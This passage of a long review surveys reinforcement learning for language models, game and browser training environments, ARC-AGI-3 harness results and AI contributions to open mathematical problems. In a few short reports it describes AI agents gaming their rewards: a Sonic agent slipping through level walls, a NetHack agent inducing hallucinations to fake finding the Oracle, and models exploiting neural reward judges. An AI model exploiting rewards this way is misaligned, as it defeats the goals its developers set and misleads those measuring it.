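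Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35 per cent of the improvement. But forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed places cut its score by more than half. The trained model had evidently learned when to stop and reconsider, which no simple rule could imitate. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude only that the choices learned through reinforcement learning are more useful than the trained model's own score with many attempts suggests, not that reinforcement learning creates new lines of reasoning.

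Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, and a practitioners' report, *What Broke & Why* (2026), made similar comparisons.

| Source | Test | One attempt, before and after training | Many attempts, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 120 AIME problems | 10.3% → 19.8% | 61.6% → 61.4% (256 attempts) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 120 AIME problems | 19.8% → 28.3% | 68.3% → 66.8% (256 attempts) |
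| Bangera and Gupta | Reasoning problems | 58.0% → 61.3% | 94.5% → 96.9% (256 attempts) |
| *What Broke & Why* | 30 problems | not reported here | 20 solved → 19 solved (64 attempts) |

Bangera and Gupta read their result as proof that the knowledge was already in the base model. Their figures support this less well than their title suggests, because the trained model solved more problems than the base model with 256 attempts, as people who think training adds new abilities would predict. Their better evidence is that simple probes detected planted reasoning mistakes about equally well at all 13 stages of training, so the model's internal representation of mistakes did not seem to get clearer. But training improved pass@1 by only 3.3 points, so there may have been little change to find.

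*What Broke & Why* reports that its result led to a longer training run being cancelled. The paper acknowledges that 30 problems is a small number and that it did not try ProRL's method, the one claimed to expand a model's abilities.

Part of any gain may have nothing to do with knowledge, because a model also fails a problem if it runs out of tokens before answering. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) therefore counts a solved problem as new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight of its attempts at it and got every one wrong. By this standard, reinforcement learning mostly taught models to finish within the token limit and to be more reliable, and rarely to solve new problems. Eight wrong answers are a lenient test of whether a problem is new to a model, so finding few such cases supports the view that training mostly sharpens abilities the model already has.

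On balance, Yue and colleagues were right about ordinary training runs on familiar mathematics, but their result doesn't establish a general limit, because there are exceptions involving long training, unfamiliar tasks and combined skills. Most of the evidence comes from small models, because companies with the strongest models seldom release the base versions that outsiders need for the comparison.

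### Problems that a model sets itself

R1-Zero's problems and answer keys came from people. As a model improves, it solves more of these problems on every attempt, and the rest may be too hard for it ever to solve. In both cases, all the attempts in a group get the same result, and learning stops. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a pretrained model that writes its own programming problems at whatever level it has reached and uses a Python interpreter to check them.

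The model first proposes a short program and an input, after looking at some earlier examples. The interpreter runs the program and rejects it if it fails, does something unsafe or gives different results on different runs. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 3, so that an input of 4 gives 11. The system can turn this into three kinds of problem:

- Given the program and the input 4, predict the output.
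- Given the program and the output 11, find an input that produces it.
- Given several inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

The model then tries to solve the problems, and the interpreter checks its answers. It gets one reward for solving a problem and another for proposing one that it solves only some of the time, which discourages problems that are too easy or too hard to learn from. The researchers reported better average results in mathematics and programming than those of comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. The "zero" in the name means only that people chose none of the problems, since the model had already learned from human text and code in pretraining.

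A model that invents all of its problems may keep returning to what it already knows. SPICE, a 2025 method from Meta, bases the problems on a corpus of documents instead. The model reads a document and writes a question that the document answers, then tries to answer the question without seeing the document. This brings in outside information and works for subjects other than programming, but a mistake in the document or a badly written question will produce a wrong reward.

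### When checking is easier than producing

A model can also judge its own answers without an interpreter or a document, but this helps only if it is better at checking answers than at producing them. Song and colleagues studied this difference, called the generation-verification gap, in *Mind the Gap* (2024).

The condition is easy to derive. Suppose a share p of the model's answers is right, and that its checker accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. Among the accepted answers, the share that is right is:

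pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If 30 per cent of a model's answers are correct (p = 0.3), and the checker accepts 80 per cent of correct answers (a = 0.8) and 40 per cent of wrong ones (b = 0.4), then 0.24/0.52, or about 46 per cent, of the accepted answers are correct, so training on them should help. If a and b are equal, the share stays at 30 per cent, and if b is larger than a, it falls below that. Running code against good tests in a Python interpreter brings b close to zero.

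In factoring, the gap in difficulty between finding an answer and checking it is large. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but a single multiplication confirms that they are 83 and 97. For a fact such as a person's date of birth, there may be no gap, because a model that can't produce the date can't check it either.

Song and colleagues measured the gap on school word problems for Qwen 1.5 models of different sizes. With one method of self-checking, it was −1.6 per cent for the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, +7.5 per cent for the 7-billion model and −6.1 per cent for the 14-billion model. With a method that had the 14-billion model reason before judging, its gap was about +1.8 per cent. A larger model is therefore not always a better judge of its own work, and small differences in how it checks can decide whether self-training helps or harms.

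DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning because models learned to exploit weaknesses in those networks. For writing and other tasks without a reliable verifier, it used human examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

### Silver and Sutton's argument

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI must learn mainly from experience to surpass people. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. They think developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model. More importantly, that data by definition lacks new theorems and inventions. They expect experience to get richer as the learner becomes more capable, whereas the learner soon outgrows any fixed method for generating artificial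 data. Their main example is AlphaProof, which began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more.

They expect the new systems to differ from current ones in four ways. The systems would learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years, act and observe through more than conversation, take their rewards from the consequences of their actions, and reason in ways that need not resemble human thought. The point about rewards depends on the difference between judging something in advance and seeing how it turns out. For example, an expert who only reads a cake recipe will mark down a good idea they don't appreciate, while someone who eats the cake can report whether it tastes good.

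R1-Zero meets little of this description. Each problem was a separate episode, and the model's parameters stopped changing when training ended. It cannot use tools, and most of its rewards came from comparing its answers with results people already knew. The part of the description it came closest to meeting was reasoning in its own way, since it mixed English and Chinese within solutions. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

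Absolute Zero comes closer because its rewards depend on what happens when a program runs, and because the problems it generates for itself change as it learns. In the survey on learning beyond human supervision, generating one's own tasks is a condition for the more autonomous levels of learning. But Absolute Zero works only with short programs, and its actions have no consequences beyond the current problem.

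The dispute about sharpening matters here too. If reinforcement learning could only select from what pretraining had taught, more experience would not take a model beyond human knowledge. Silver and Sutton can point to game-playing programs that discovered new strategies through self-play, but games have exact rules and a clear winner. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* objects that reinforcement learning has trouble generalising to problems without a clear right answer, and that reasoning models do not necessarily do better at factual or creative tasks. Silver and Sutton reply in advance that the world is full of measurable results, such as costs, exam scores and heart rates. A measurement may be a poor stand-in for what people want, however, and they propose to let users' feedback correct the choice of rewards over time. (Silver has since left to found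 a company, Ineffable Intelligence, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).)

Silver and Sutton also expect physical experience to slow self-improvement, because a drug trial can't be rushed. A learner whose experience consists of symbols avoids that particular delay, since an interpreter can run thousands of short programs in the time it takes to mix one chemical sample.

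## Games, browsers and desktops as training grounds, 2016 to 2026

A Python interpreter gives a learner quick and reliable feedback, but only about programs. In December 2016, OpenAI tried to turn games, websites and office software into training material too. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) describes a platform on which a learner sees the pixels of a screen and sends back key presses and mouse clicks, much as a person operates a remote desktop. In principle, the same learner could play a racing game, book a flight or edit a spreadsheet.

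### Universe and World of Bits

Universe had about a thousand environments, most of them small browser games. OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience in some of them to master unfamiliar ones quickly. Ilya Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that the platform's most important product would be general-purpose algorithms that could do this. Clark (2016), in *Issue 19*, of his newsletter Import AI, wrote that environments and computing power were becoming the new strategic battleground, in place of fixed datasets. (Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time.)

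The agents began with random numbers in their neural networks, so they pressed keys at random until something earned a reward. This worked for Pong, a simple tennis game, and for some racing games. After an hour of training, an agent won at Pong by 17 points out of a possible 21, while people lost by 11 because the game ran at four times its normal speed. In several browser tasks, however, the agents almost never found a reward, so OpenAI had to train them to imitate recordings of people.

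The browser tasks came from a related project, which *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) presented as a way to study agents on material that people had made for their own use. The first set had 80 small tasks, from clicking a particular button to answering a message in a simulated email program.

Random clicking almost never succeeds on such tasks. Universe's screens had 1,024 × 768 pixels, or about 786,000. A button of 100 × 30 pixels covers 3,000 of them, so a random click hits it about once in 262 tries. If a form requires five such clicks in the right order, a random sequence of five succeeds about once in 1.2 trillion tries. At 60 clicks a second, that would take more than 3,000 years on average. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) note in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration* that one mistake can ruin a whole sequence of actions, and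 that an agent that never succeeds stops learning.

People can read, so they know what a button marked "Search" does and don't click at random. An agent that starts with only pixels has to discover that the label matters.

Universe also had practical problems. Its programs could not run faster than real time, and they kept running while the agent chose its next action. Only a hundred of the browser games came with rewards, which a separate program read from the on-screen score, often unreliably. OpenAI admitted in *Retro Contest* (2018) that it had not been able to get good results from Universe, and it replaced the platform with Gym Retro, a collection of old console games.

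The contest tested a more modest kind of transfer, between levels of the Sonic the Hedgehog games. Practice on some levels nearly doubled an agent's performance on new ones. But the agents still did far worse than people, even with about 18 hours on each new level compared with one hour for people. One agent also learned to earn points by slipping through the walls of a level, which nobody had intended.

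Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the browser tasks, later called the project "way too early". In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that rewards were too rare for an agent that only pressed keys at random, and that the field needed language models first. He also thought the emphasis on games was a mistake, because he couldn't see how training on games would produce something like an accountant.

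### Starting from a language model

NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game displayed in letters and punctuation marks, made the problem of rare rewards especially clear. The dungeon is different in every game, death is permanent, and a win can take tens of thousands of moves. In a 2021 NeurIPS contest, the best hand-written program had a median score almost three times that of the best neural network, and no entry came close to winning the game.

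In 2023, Martin Klissarov and colleagues introduced Motif, a method that uses a language model to reward an agent playing NetHack. They showed Llama 2 pairs of messages from the game and asked which event was better for the player, then turned its preferences into a reward and trained an ordinary agent on it. This agent got a higher game score than one trained directly on the score. Llama 2's training text included enough about dungeon games that it preferred events such as finding a staircase, so the agent could learn from small signs of progress long before it reached a larger goal. The agent could also exploit the reward. When the task was to find a character called the Oracle, it learned to make its own character hallucinate, so that other creatures looked like the Oracle.

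Recognising progress in a game is much easier than making it. In 2024 Davide Paglieri and colleagues had language models play NetHack themselves in a test called BALROG, and the best model completed about 1.5 per cent of the game on average. Several models did worse when they received pictures as well as text.

Pokémon suited language models better because the game doesn't advance until the player acts, mistakes have mild consequences, and people have written a vast number of guides to it. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three of the eight badges in Pokémon Red, while a model from the year before had never left the starting house. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue that May. Its first complete run took about 800 hours, compared with perhaps 30 for a person. Its harness supplied a text description of the map, read from the game's memory, and extra copies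 of the model to find routes.

Harnesses have since become simpler. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed using only pictures of the screen. It also beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the cutoff for the model's training text. The second result is better evidence of skill, although the model had surely read a lot about the first Slay the Spire.

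SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind presented in November 2025, comes closest to what Universe's designers wanted. It is built on Gemini and plays commercial 3D games through the screen, keyboard and mouse. DeepMind reported that it completed about twice as many tasks as the first SIMA, from 2024, and did better in games that neither version had trained on. It could also practise without people. Gemini proposed tasks and scored the attempts, and training on these attempts improved the next version of the agent. Because the scores came from Gemini rather than from the game, the value of this practice was limited by how well Gemini judged the attempts. SIMA 2 still had trouble with long tasks and could remember only a short stretch of play.

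OpenAI also returned to websites. It released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and its internal name for the part that operates a computer was "World of Bits 2". In The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, members of the team explain that they start with a pretrained model and apply reinforcement learning only once it can complete basic tasks. They give it tools without telling it when to use them, and reward the final result. This is Karpathy's order of work, and it solves the problem of the 3,000 years, because a model that can already read the form succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

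It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from language. The same team estimated that it had used roughly 100,000 times the computing power of the 2017 project. But extra power alone would not have been enough for the agent in the example above. The five-click form would have taken it about twelve days on average, and a seven-click form would again have taken more than two thousand years.

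### Whether practice in games improves anything else

Researchers can test Karpathy's doubt about games and accountants by training a language model on a game, then giving it problems unrelated to the game.

Bo Liu and colleagues did this in 2025 with a method called SPIRAL, in which a model plays simple two-player games against itself. One was Kuhn poker, which has only three cards. Each player receives one and can bet or pass, and the higher card wins unless somebody folds. Self-play keeps the difficulty right because the opponent improves as fast as the learner. However, the second player has a small advantage in Kuhn poker, so comparing rewards directly would give the model credit for playing second. The researchers therefore compared each result with the average for the same seat.

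Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, improved by 8.6 per cent on mathematics tests and 8.4 per cent on general reasoning tests after training on Kuhn poker alone. Fine-tuning on 25,000 records of expert play helped less. The researchers thought the model had learned habits useful outside poker, such as going through cases one by one and working out expected values.

In ViGaL, also from 2025, Yunfei Xie and colleagues used pictures to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the arcade game Snake and on puzzles about rotated objects. The model's average score on mathematics problems with diagrams rose by about 3 points, slightly more than that of a comparable model trained directly on such problems. Snake helped more with problems about coordinates, while the rotation puzzles helped more with angles and lengths.

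| | SPIRAL | ViGaL |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Practice | Kuhn poker against itself | Snake and rotation puzzles |
| Reported gain in mathematics | 8.6 per cent | About 3 points |

These results call for caution because both models belong to the Qwen family, and an older Qwen model gained 21 points on a mathematics benchmark from random rewards. Any kind of practice may also just teach a model to finish its answers in the right format. SPIRAL's results fit this explanation fairly well, since a model that had already learned to reason at length gained only about 2 per cent. ViGaL's results are harder to explain this way, because better formatting should not make one game help more with angles and another with coordinates, though these differences are small.

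To settle the matter, researchers would need to train a second copy of each model on the same games, with the same number of updates but random rewards, and test both copies on problems newer than the model. Other work suggests that the benefit is largest on tasks similar to the training games. In the 2025 paper lmgame-Bench, Lanxiang Hu and colleagues reported that training on one game improved performance on unfamiliar games and planning puzzles. DeepMind claimed only that SIMA 2 had kept Gemini's ability to reason, not that thousands of hours of play had improved it.

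### Unfamiliar games without instructions

Most popular games have guides, and models have trained on them. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, uses games that nobody has written about. François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Earlier versions of the benchmark used puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that models had become familiar with that format, whether or not their developers intended it. In one test, Gemini 3 correctly used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, even though the prompt did not mention it.

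The new games have a board of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the objects are and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The designers used no letters, numbers or familiar symbols in the games. To check that two games were different enough, they tested whether a single program that solved both could be less than half as long as two separate solutions. Except on the easy opening levels, they wanted random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately different from the public ones, and 55 of them are for testing commercial models.

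The score depends on actions, while thinking is free. If a is the number of actions the agent took on a level and h is the human baseline, then:

level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. An unfinished level scores zero. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so efficiency on early levels can't make up for failure on later ones.

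Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 10 actions each. An agent takes 10, 10, 20 and 40 actions on the first four levels and never finishes the fifth. Its score is:

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.0625 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 4/15 ≈ 27%

An agent can finish most of the game and still score 27 per cent, so a low score may result from failure or just from wasted moves.

The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public in San Francisco and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. So the claim that people can solve all the games doesn't mean that a typical person can. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among only the players who completed it. OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average tester would have scored about 48 per cent on the public games.

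When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40 per cent and GPT-5.4 0.20 per cent. In a preview contest the year before, a small network had scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. It learned from scratch which actions change the picture, but it mostly won by trying as many actions as possible.

Some of the models' trouble may have come from reading the board. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, which kept the logic as closely as possible but replaced the grid with short strings. On these, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people. The foundation denies that perception was the obstacle. It points to a variant of one game in which Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent alone and 97.1 per cent in a harness built at Duke University. But that harness let the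 model run Python on its past observations, which would help it read the board as well as plan. In another game, the model scored zero with or without the harness.

Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.16 per cent in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September under ARC Prize's standard conditions, and 99.9 per cent under different ones.

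### Astra's two scores

The foundation's standard harness sends a model the current board and lets it choose what notes to carry to the next turn, but discards its private reasoning after every action. OpenAI complained about this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8 per cent. At each move, the model had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and short notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the conversation once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, that limit allows only about 42 boards.

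OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised the conversation when it became too long, instead of losing the beginning (a technique called compaction). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

The foundation then tested Astra both ways. Its Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs for the 55 games it uses to test commercial models.

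| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With its memory intact, Astra did almost equally well however much it reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with no reasoning effort, it beat its own best standard score by 34 points. Without that memory, more reasoning mostly helped, and usually made the run cheaper as well, probably because the model wasted fewer moves. (The score for low effort is below the score for none, so these figures are not very precise.)

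TNW's headline overstates the point, though. The two settings roughly tripled Sol's score, but only to 38 per cent on the easier public games, while Astra got nearly everything right on the harder ones. On the standard harness, where both models had the same handicap, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent, so most of the gap comes from the models themselves. Many reports compared 99.9 with 7.8, which combines the effects of a better model and a better harness.

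Whether the second score is fair depends on what one wants to measure. The foundation had warned in March against harnesses designed for the benchmark, because their results reflect the ingenuity of their builders. But keeping notes of one's own reasoning is a general technique. OpenAI uses the same settings in its products, and human testers could remember their plans between moves. The foundation still thinks a truly general system should manage under the standard conditions, and it now publishes both scores.

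Astra's efficiency surprised the foundation, which had expected AI to need more exploration than people even after it could finish the games. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Models seem either to fail to work out a game at all or to play it about as efficiently as a person.

ARC Prize also looked at Astra's notes, which turned pictures into symbols. Astra recorded positions as coordinates, moving parts as numbered lengths and plans as short instructions, such as extending one part to 3, pulling another back to 2 and then shortening the first to 1. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 had already begun to write equations for reflections. When Astra could run code, it went further and wrote a program to find routes through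 a maze with guards. It added rules for combat and moving patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. Astra had built a world model that people can read, using its own actions within a single game.

ARC Prize (2026) gave its mid-year prize for open-source entries to a small language model that also plays by writing and running Python. Such a player relies heavily on its training on code. Universe's agents had to map pixels directly to key presses, and their training gave them no way to write down a theory of the game.

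Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6 per cent, while the published version said 99.9. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford University, saw OpenAI's shifting figures as a sign of "benchmaxxing", which means running a test in many slightly different ways to find the best result. The two numbers match the scores for maximum and high effort in the table, so OpenAI may just have switched to the better one. The choice hardly matters in this case, because the lowest score is 96.7.

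A more serious possibility is that developers trained their models on thousands of artificial games in the same style. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could be done and suggests that it happened with the earlier benchmarks. The private games differ from the public ones so that such practice helps less, but outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data. If Astra did practise on similar games, its result would show broad transfer within one kind of game but would be weaker evidence of how it handles unfamiliar problems in general.

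OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims the model "saturates" the benchmark. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day date the creation of artificial general intelligence to about this time. The foundation calls Astra a step change and real progress towards generalisation, but does not claim it is generally intelligent. The games are small and predictable, and each has a definite goal. For its next benchmarks, the foundation is considering how to test open-ended invention and recursive self-improvement.

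The run that scored 99.9 per cent also cost more than a human player, at about $342 per game. The foundation paid its testers about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished. Work on harnesses has continued with *VISTA* (2026), published in October, which tests one for visual reasoning on the 25 public games. The foundation doesn't count results on those games as a measure of progress because designers can study them in advance.

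### Office work on a computer

Karpathy had wanted an agent that could do an accountant's work. The closest test of this is OSWorld, which Tianbao Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has 369 tasks in real applications, such as correcting a spreadsheet or changing a browser's settings, and a program checks the computer afterwards to see whether the agent succeeded. People completed about 72 per cent of the tasks, and the best model at the time completed about 12 per cent. By early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting scores around the human level on a corrected version of the test.

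Scores on its successor, OSWorld 2.0, need more careful reading because full completion and partial credit are separate measures. Suppose a task has ten steps and an agent has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. Its partial credit will average 90 per cent, but it will complete the task only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Partial credit is useful for tracking progress on long tasks, where full completion may stay near zero while the agent improves. But an employer may have no use for an invoice that is 90 per cent correct, and may be worse off with it than without it if somebody has to find the mistake.

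Astra did much worse on other tests of office work than on the games. It scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, in which an agent completes business procedures across several applications, according to OpenAI's own figures reported by Live Science. On GDPval-AA v2, the firm Artificial Analysis's test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, Astra ranked well below its predecessor Sol, which it had beaten easily at ARC-AGI-3.

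Part of the reason may be that players can see when a game level is over, while an agent working on a spreadsheet often has to decide for itself whether the work is finished and correct. According to The Decoder, Edward Sun of OpenAI's agent team told an interviewer that a model can reliably improve at any task whose result someone can grade. For much office work, the hard part is building the grader.

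## Open problems in mathematics, October 2025 to December 2026

Mathematical work can be checked in a way that office work can't, and an unsolved problem should have no existing solution for a model to reproduce. But the first widely reported successes showed that it can be hard to know whether a problem is unsolved.

### Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, runs a website that lists each as open or solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open ones. Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found solutions in published papers he had missed. The search was useful to Bloom, but GPT-5 hadn't solved the problems itself, and Weil withdrew the claim.

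People also miss old papers. The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, records that a "vibe-coded" Lean proof, written by a chatbot from people's instructions, settled Erdős problem 707 the same month. The mathematicians Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon found the counterexample themselves and used ChatGPT for the formal proof. They then discovered that Marshall Hall had published a counterexample in 1947, long before Erdős offered $1,000 for an answer.

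In November, Alexeev gave problem 124 to Aristotle, Harmonic's formal system, which returned a complete Lean proof after about six hours. The problem concerns a few whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7, whose reciprocals add up to at least 1 after you subtract 1 from each number (here 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1). The question is whether every large enough number can be written as a sum of powers of these numbers, without using the same power of the same number twice.

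The statement Aristotle received counted 1 as a power of each number, which makes the problem easy. In order of size, the powers of 3, 4 and 7 are then 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. For each power x in this list, the earlier powers of 3 add up to at least (x − 1)/2, those of 4 to at least (x − 1)/3, and those of 7 to at least (x − 1)/6, for a total of at least x − 1. So if every whole number up to that total is a sum of some of the earlier powers, including x leaves no gap, and the same argument applies to the next power.

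Without the ones, the list begins at 3 and the argument can't start. Aristotle's proof was valid for the exact statement it received, but it left open this harder version, which Erdős and three colleagues had posed in 1996.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini, on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Aletheia writes a solution in ordinary language, criticises it and revises it. Of its answers, 212 passed its own checks, and mathematicians could clearly grade 200 of those. They found that 137 were fundamentally wrong and another 50 were correct only for a reading of the problem that Erdős could not have meant. The other 13 were real solutions, but 8 of them were already in the literature. DeepMind concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

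DeepMind also proposed rating each result for autonomy and significance. The autonomy rating describes whether people did most of the work, collaborated with the AI, or let the AI work essentially alone. The significance rating runs from 0, for negligible novelty, to 4, for a landmark breakthrough. DeepMind gave one of Aletheia's papers, a calculation of certain constants in arithmetic geometry, the highest rating for autonomy but only a 2 for significance, which means publishable research, and it claimed no results rated 3 or 4.

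### Larger claims in 2026

Erdős's unit distance problem was much better known. The problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that for every positive ε, however small, the count stays below n^(1+ε) when n is large. In 2026 an OpenAI system disproved this. The counterexample had to be an infinite family of arrangements, in which the number of pairs grows faster than some fixed power of n greater than 1, because the conjecture concerns what happens as n grows.

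The Live Science opinion article *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* treats the counterexample as an established result. It also presents the result as a good test of originality, because mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades and mostly expected the opposite answer.

In August, OpenAI released ten results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with proofs in Lean. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by the Italian software company noze, lists three things a reader still has to check in such a release: whether the file assumes an extra axiom, whether it contains a shortcut such as "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without proof, and whether the formal statement matches the conjecture in the title. Aristotle's proof of problem 124 passed the first two checks, but its formal statement did not match the conjecture.

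The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth flow can develop infinite values. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each problem. OpenAI announced an apparent solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes it as a solution to part of the problem, and says it reportedly cost $15 million and used 10,000 AI systems in parallel.

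Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* reported that mathematicians were sceptical, partly because of complaints that OpenAI had relied on other researchers' earlier work more than it acknowledged. In December, UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* cited a BBC report that people had still not verified the solution with the confidence they had in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

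In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs. The company warned that the others could contain errors, so outsiders began to formalise the results they cared about.

*Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) addresses the Calderón problem, the question of whether electrical measurements on an object's surface determine how well its interior conducts. OpenAI had published a Lean proof about cases in which they do not, and the paper gives one for a case in which they essentially do. It also lists other people's formal proofs of OpenAI's results in harmonic analysis and quantum physics. Sela Navot and Jeroen Zuiddam, working independently, extended a bound on how fast computers can multiply large matrices from complex numbers to every other number system of the same general kind. Extending a result is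 a more demanding check than compiling someone else's file, because it requires knowing which parts of the argument carry over.

All of these are successes that companies chose to announce, so they don't show how often AI fails. Choosing the problems and the budget in advance gives a better measure of that. AI solved 2 of the 68 problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set within the fixed budget, or about 3 per cent. With so few problems, the underlying rate for similar ones could be anywhere from under 1 to about 10 per cent. Aletheia found apparently new solutions to 5 of 700 problems, a lower rate, though the model, the problems and the effort per problem were all different.

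Spectacular individual results are possible even when the success rate on a fixed budget is low. A company that can spend $15 million on one problem and can leave its failures unreported will have breakthroughs to report even if most of its attempts fail.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers thin out as numbers get larger, at a rate that mathematicians can predict. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann found that the errors in the prediction depend on the zeros of the zeta function, which are the complex numbers at which it equals zero. One way to count primes, written ψ(x), is to go through the whole numbers up to x and add the logarithm of p for every power of a prime p. Up to 10, the powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, which gives ψ(10) ≈ 7.83. The prediction is simply x, and the exact formula is:

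ψ(x) = x − Σ x^ρ/ρ − smaller terms

The sum runs over the zeros ρ, except the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Each contributes a wave, and the wave from a zero with real part β grows like x^β. Riemann's hypothesis is that β is always 1/2. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs with real parts β and 1 − β, so 1/2 gives the smallest possible errors. For x = 10^24, x^(1/2) is 10^12, but a zero with real part 7/8 would produce a wave that grows like x^(7/8), which is 10^21, a billion times larger.

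AI had already contributed to weaker results. In August 2026, Alpöge and Furman posted a proof that more than two thirds of the zeros lie on the line where the real part is 1/2 and are simple, meaning that none counts twice. Conrey had reached two fifths in 1989. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof of the August result that another mathematician, Lamzouri, found within weeks. OpenAI's October manuscripts argued that no zero has a real part above 11/12 or, in a stronger version, above 7/8. Previously, nobody had been able to rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist, wrote his own Lean proof of the 11/12 result for the zeta function.

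Neither approach was close to a full proof. A third of the infinitely many zeros could still be off the line, and the bound of 7/8 allowed them to be anywhere between 1/8 and 7/8.

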